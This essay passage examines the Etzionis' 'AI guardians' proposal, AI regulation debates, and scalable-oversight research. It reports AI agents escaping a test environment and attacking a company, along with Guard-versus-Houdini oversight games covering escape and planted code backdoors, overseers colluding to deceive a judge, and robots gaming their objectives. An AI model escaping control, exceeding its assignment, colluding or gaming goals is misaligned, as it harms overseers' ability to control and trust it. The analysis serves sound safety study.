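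Their best argument is that the victims of excessive caution are hard to see. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, everyone can see who suffered, but few people notice those who die waiting for a good one. O'Sullivan and Thierer blamed the slow approval of misoprostol, a stomach ulcer drug, for as many as 15,000 deaths. They made the same argument about driverless cars, which they expected to cut American road deaths, around 40,000 in 2016, by up to 90%. They cited a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 extra deaths and a delay of 25% to 112,400.

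Those figures depend on the cars being safer than human drivers, which is what a regulator would be trying to find out. The calculation should also include the lives a regulator saves by keeping unsafe cars off the road. Still, the argument is strong against rules that delay every system regardless of its risks, and Oren largely accepted it. He too warned that misplaced rules could deprive the public of AI's benefits.

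The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Both preferred existing agencies to a new one, and both treated killer robots as a special case. They differed more sharply over liability. O'Sullivan and Thierer wanted to keep and extend intermediaries' legal immunity for what other people do with their services, but Oren held that an AI's owner, operator or builder must always answer for the harm it does. A company that lets others build products on its AI model could claim to be an intermediary, but under Oren's rule it would also count as a builder.

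Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, counted more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, which draws on Thierer's ideas, calls such fragmentation among state laws "a tax on experimentation". The complaint is fair when states set conflicting rules for the same product, but one national law would resolve those conflicts as well as having no law would.

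### The dispute over superintelligence

Waiting for harm makes sense when people can repair the damage and learn from it. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worried that some harm might be irreversible. They challenged Oren in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) after he used a survey of AI researchers to argue that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

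The survey had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which Oren described as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell had given that answer and was still worried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Oren was criticising, had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that it would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

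Dafoe and Russell won this part of the argument, because an estimate of when something will happen does not show how dangerous it will be. They also explained that the risk comes from deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, when its effects may be impossible to predict or undo. The system does not have to be malevolent. Oren had complained that pessimists overlook AI's benefits. Dafoe and Russell replied that an engineer can study nuclear meltdowns without overlooking the benefit of cheap electricity.

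In his response, Oren apologised for having quoted an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stressed the need for data and concluded that "time will tell", but did not address the argument about objectives. In 2018, however, he returned to a small example of the same problem, a program that deletes irreplaceable files to free up disk space, and warned that an AI will pursue its goal "whether or not you like the implications". Dafoe and Russell would add that this mistake becomes far more serious as the system becomes more capable.

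Their argument counts against the Etzionis' decision in 2017 to leave superintelligence to conferences and workshops, since research that may take decades has to start long before the danger is close. They asked readers to support work on the problem and proposed no law, and their argument does not show that governments should have regulated AI research in 2016.

### Oren Etzioni's views since 2023

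In a GeekWire podcast looking back on 2023, Oren said the biggest surprise had been the arrival of general AI tools. Until then AI had been narrow, and developers had to start from scratch for each application. The change weakens his case for regulating only applications. When a system did one job, the agency responsible for that job could oversee it. Now the same general model can advise a patient, trade shares and write code, and no agency for medicine or finance is responsible for the model itself.

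His opinion of the danger from AI itself has changed much less. In an interview with GeekWire in early 2026, he rejected the idea that AI agents are a new digital species and called them "still tools". He worried about security and misuse. He called Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a "security nightmare" because agents with access to private information were reading posts that nobody controlled. He also feared that thousands of agents could flood local elections with fake media. He is still concerned about jobs, too. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (2026), he agreed with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base.

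Oren Etzioni and Max Tegmark agreed in a 2026 debate that AI should be regulated, according to its moderator, the columnist Rikki Schlott, in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*. But Oren was "terrified" of what democratic politics might do when regulation is driven by fear and a lack of understanding. He had made much the same complaint in 2018 about rules "hastily cobbled" together in response to alarmists. He does seem to trust companies less than he did in 2018. Back then he recommended the Partnership on AI, a group that included Microsoft and Apple, as one place to start discussing gaps in regulation, but in the debate he and Tegmark agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work.

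As of 2026, the law only partly follows his distinction between applications and research. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them, though it exempts models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market. California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), the computer scientist Ion Stoica objects to regulating AI based on its capabilities. The comparison in his title is imperfect, since governments license people to handle explosives before anyone gets hurt.

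An incident in July 2026 shows the limits of regulating only applications. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The harm came from the developer's own testing, before any customer was using the system. In *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark* (2026), Oren reported that he and Tegmark disagreed about whether this was rogue AI or human error. Newer laws may also fall short. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events and that the European duty to report them has important limitations.

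Oren's rule on responsibility would make OpenAI answer for the damage afterwards. A *Washington Post* editorial similarly argued that lawsuits and ruinous damages would be enough to deter reckless AI companies, according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* answered that punishment will not help once AI is out of control, and wanted to ban AI models from writing their own code. The Etzionis opposed that kind of limit on development. But Oren now agrees with Tegmark that AI systems should get only the access they need. Preventing an escape like OpenAI's would require applying that principle inside laboratories, and a government that enforced it there would be regulating research.

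## How the proposal was received, and whether AI can oversee AI

The Etzionis wanted AI researchers to work on guardians. Some colleagues, scholars and policy writers took up the idea, but the most similar technical research, called scalable oversight, has a different origin.

### Who took up the idea

Oren's own department, UW CSE, gave the article its first notice, calling it "thought-provoking" in *We need “AI guardians” that adhere to human law and values* (2016). That autumn Weld presented guardians as the best defence against a bad AI in *Beneficial AI*, a lecture to University of Washington students. He was hardly an independent supporter, having written the 1994 paper on harm with Oren. He also had a different threat in mind, because he thought it very unlikely that an AI would decide by itself to kill people but virtually certain that a bad person would tell one to. A guardian that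 holds a system to its programmers' guidelines, as the Etzionis proposed, would be useless against a programmer who wants the harm, so it would need a standard that the system's owner cannot change.

The most substantial discussion came from Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) argued that having a person supervise a machine, as a pilot supervises an autopilot, is not enough when an algorithm affects a whole society, because people disagree about what it should do. Driverless cars, for instance, may protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Society must settle such trade-offs and then check that the algorithms comply, which Rahwan suggested doing with oversight programs. He compared them to spam filters with a much wider scope, and imagined one that measures the bias of a news feed in real time and raises an alarm when the bias passes a threshold.

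Rahwan also gave a better reason for continuous monitoring than the Etzionis did. Some cars contained "defeat devices" that let them pass official emissions tests but pollute more on the road. A driverless car might recognise a simulated test, perhaps because it contains too many ethical dilemmas, and drive differently in traffic. A guardian that monitors the car on the road could catch this even if the car learns nothing after it leaves the factory. Rahwan misread the Etzionis' word "operational" as a sign that guardians would study behaviour instead of source code, but they used it only for systems that do first-line work.

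Rahwan cited *AI Assisted Ethics* rather than the article in *Communications*. John Nay's *Law Informs Code*, which proposes using law to align AI with people, also cites the Etzionis' longer work. The proposal is harder to find in recent legal writing on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists more than twenty earlier legal works on artificial agents, none by the Etzionis.

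*Issues in Science and Technology*, which published the Etzionis' 2017 article and Wallach's reply, has twice reminded readers of the guardian proposal. *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (2021) did so when governments met to discuss such weapons. *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (2023) did so when more than 1,000 executives, researchers and scholars called for a six-month pause, although the Etzionis had argued in their article against slowing the field.

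Guardians also came up in a news story about AI in medical care, R Street Institute's *Experts*. Critics feared that an AI caregiver might control or harm a vulnerable patient in a misguided attempt to look after her. One of the Etzionis replied that "we have laws", which guardians could enforce, and that legislation covers 90% of the behaviour people care about. This is a good answer for his example, stop signs, but a law against assault does not settle how hard a robot may press a reluctant patient to take her pills.

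### Can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis argued that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit or short-circuit it. They compared the guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects but is quite reliable, and which a person can trip in an emergency.

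A circuit breaker works because too much current overheats the wires, and current is easy to measure. Appliances also don't disguise the current they draw. A monitor that compares a car's speed with the limit works in much the same way. But no single measurement reveals that a bank's program is using race, so a guardian for the bank has to use judgement. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni wrote that guardians will need to become smarter as operational programs improve, which is not true of circuit breakers. This is compatible with the comparison to a breaker if a guardian can lag behind the system it oversees, but then it matters how far.

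Researchers on scalable oversight have tried to find out whether AI can oversee AI. They study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they may be unable to assess, a problem that *The Oversight Game* (2025) traces to a paper Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, the same year as the Etzionis' article. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions many examples of small, specialised checkers that improved a strong language model in some respect, which gives some support to the circuit-breaker view. However, according to *The Oversight Game*, a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that weak language models can judge strong ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in capability is too large.

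Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on the gap. (One of the colleagues was Max Tegmark, Oren's opponent in the 2026 debate.) They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and they rated each model separately in the two roles. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating, G, and the Houdini's rating, H:

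p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points higher wins ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a rough measure of each model's general capability, its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that capability makes no difference below some minimum, then improves play steadily, and stops helping once a player has mastered the game.

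They used the fitted lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The table shows their estimates for a target 400 points more capable than the first Guard, using the best number of steps for each game.

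| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is not reassuring, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. But the researchers did not measure any of the four figures in games with a 400-point gap. They extrapolated them from lines that they assumed would not level off. In the Backdoor Code games actually played, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. The games were also artificial. The researchers told the models to misbehave, the planted faults were often obvious to people, and another language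 model decided who had won the wargames.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, which supports the view in *Keeping AI Legal* that guardians must improve. In Wargames, though, the Houdini's capability made almost no difference, so the low estimate must come mostly from the game itself, which is hard for the defender whatever the capability gap. Backdoor Code started out in the Guard's favour, but extra capability helped the attacker more than the Guard. A guardian's success therefore depends on its task as well as its intelligence, and a circuit breaker has about the easiest task a guardian could have.

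How reliable a guardian must be depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Engels and colleagues point out that American safety standards for nuclear reactors require core damage to occur less than once in 10,000 years. They also show that if each round of oversight has a probability p of failing irreversibly, the chance of keeping control through n rounds is (1 − p)^n. Even at 1% per round, that chance falls to half after about 69 rounds. Few of the Etzionis' examples involve irreversible failures. If a guardian wrongly lets a bank's program refuse a loan, the bank can reopen the application, so even a mediocre guardian would be worth having there. A guardian for autonomous weapons would have to be far more reliable.

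### Do guardians share the faults of what they guard?

The Etzionis wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2017 that machines, however smart, have "no goals or motivations of their own", and that it was hard to see why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington. *Keeping AI Legal* had argued that guardians are much less likely than human inspectors to violate the privacy or intellectual property of those they review, because guardians have no motives or interests.

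As Dafoe and Russell had argued against Oren Etzioni, a badly specified objective is enough to make a machine dangerous. Weld gave his students the example of a robot whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It will make messes so that it can clean them up. If its owner forbids that, it may turn off the lights and leave obstacles on the floor so that a person will make the mess.

A guardian can go wrong in the same way. An AI auditor will learn to report trivial violations if a company rates it by the number it finds, or to report nothing if the company penalises false alarms heavily. Even if a guardian has no interests of its own, the people it works for do. Somebody would have to run the AI audit that the Etzionis proposed for Google's search engine and receive the results, so the safety of Google's trade secrets would depend on that person's honesty.

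The Etzionis asked whether guardians might face the same problems as the systems they oversee. They answered that operational programs exist to make machines more efficient, while guardians exist to oversee those programs. But a designer's purpose does not determine what a program learns. A guardian built by machine learning may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. If it learned to judge loans from a bank's old decisions, it would not flag a program that repeats them.

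Kolt approaches the problem through the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on someone else's behalf. Their employers usually control them through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. His doubts also apply to guardians, because a guardian's owner delegates supervision to it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face far exceeded their assignment, and a guardian built on a similar model might do the same.

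The Etzionis would have had a better answer if they had argued from what guardians can do instead of what they are for. Weld taught that harm comes from an agent's "effectors", the means by which it acts on the world, rather than its intelligence, so even a very clever robot vacuum cleaner is close to harmless. By that standard, the Etzionis' guardians range widely in how dangerous they are, from auditors that only write reports, which can mislead people, to monitors that can kill people because they control a car's brakes.

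### Who guards the guardians?

The question of who will guard the guardians comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who was writing about the men a husband sets to guard his wife. He expected her to seduce the guards first. The Etzionis raised the question in at least four articles and never claimed to have solved it. In *Keeping AI Legal* they admitted that they had "no new answer".

The Etzionis' earliest suggestion, in *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*, was to divide power among guardians that check one another. This helps only if the guardians fail in different ways. If two guardians review the same cases and each misses 10% of violations, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they have the same blind spot. Engels and colleagues add that advanced AI systems in a debate might cooperate to deceive the judge. The Etzionis knew that markets and politics need rules against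 collusion, but they did not explain how to detect it between programs. The third layer of overseers they proposed in 2017 has the same difficulties and would itself need oversight.

Competition on reputation, which the Etzionis also counted on, works only when customers can see a guardian's failures. A car's owner will soon notice a monitor that brakes for shadows, but she may not notice one that lets the car pass too close to cyclists until it hits somebody. A bank might also prefer an auditor that is known for missing violations.

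Caleb Watney, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, proposed making the guardians' software and inputs public, so that "everyone watches the watcher". This would end secrecy, but Rahwan had pointed out that a learning system's source code reveals little about its behaviour. Outsiders would have to run the guardian on test cases, which would amount to an automated audit.

All these answers give people the final say, but the Etzionis changed their minds about which people. In February 2016 they wrote that "the people subject to software should have the final say". In September, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* gave ultimate authority to those who build and employ the technology, because they are responsible for it. In the loan case, this moves the final say from the applicants to the bank.

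People would exercise that authority through an off switch. In 2017 Oren Etzioni wanted every AI to have an "impregnable" one. Even if no machine could disable it, someone would still have to know when to use it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. An off switch creates a different illusion, because it lets people stop an AI without helping them understand when they should. The Etzionis proposed guardians because people lack that understanding.

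Knight Capital, a trading firm, had such power in 2012. As Weld told his students, its new automated system made 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. The firm's staff intervened without knowing what was wrong. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that they had removed new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

A guardian could supply the missing understanding by telling people when to act. But if the guardian misses a problem, they won't use the switch, so they need a way to check the guardian without following its reasoning. Gaube and colleagues describe how a hospital might oversee an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Software flags possible misdiagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. A safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance, and a compliance officer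 can order retraining. None of these people has to know how the tool reads a scan. The hospital could also test the flagging software by giving it misdiagnoses that doctors have already found and counting how many it misses.

Humans have this kind of authority only where someone eventually learns the right answer. In medicine, a later scan or operation often reveals it. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so its staff have much less to check a guardian against.

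People must also be willing to do the checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which deals with AI systems that do AI research, distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that happens, because companies may skip it out of negligence or to save money. The important measure is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves. Guardians would increase the capacity for oversight, but a company that trusts them may also run many more AI systems with the same staff, which could widen the gap.
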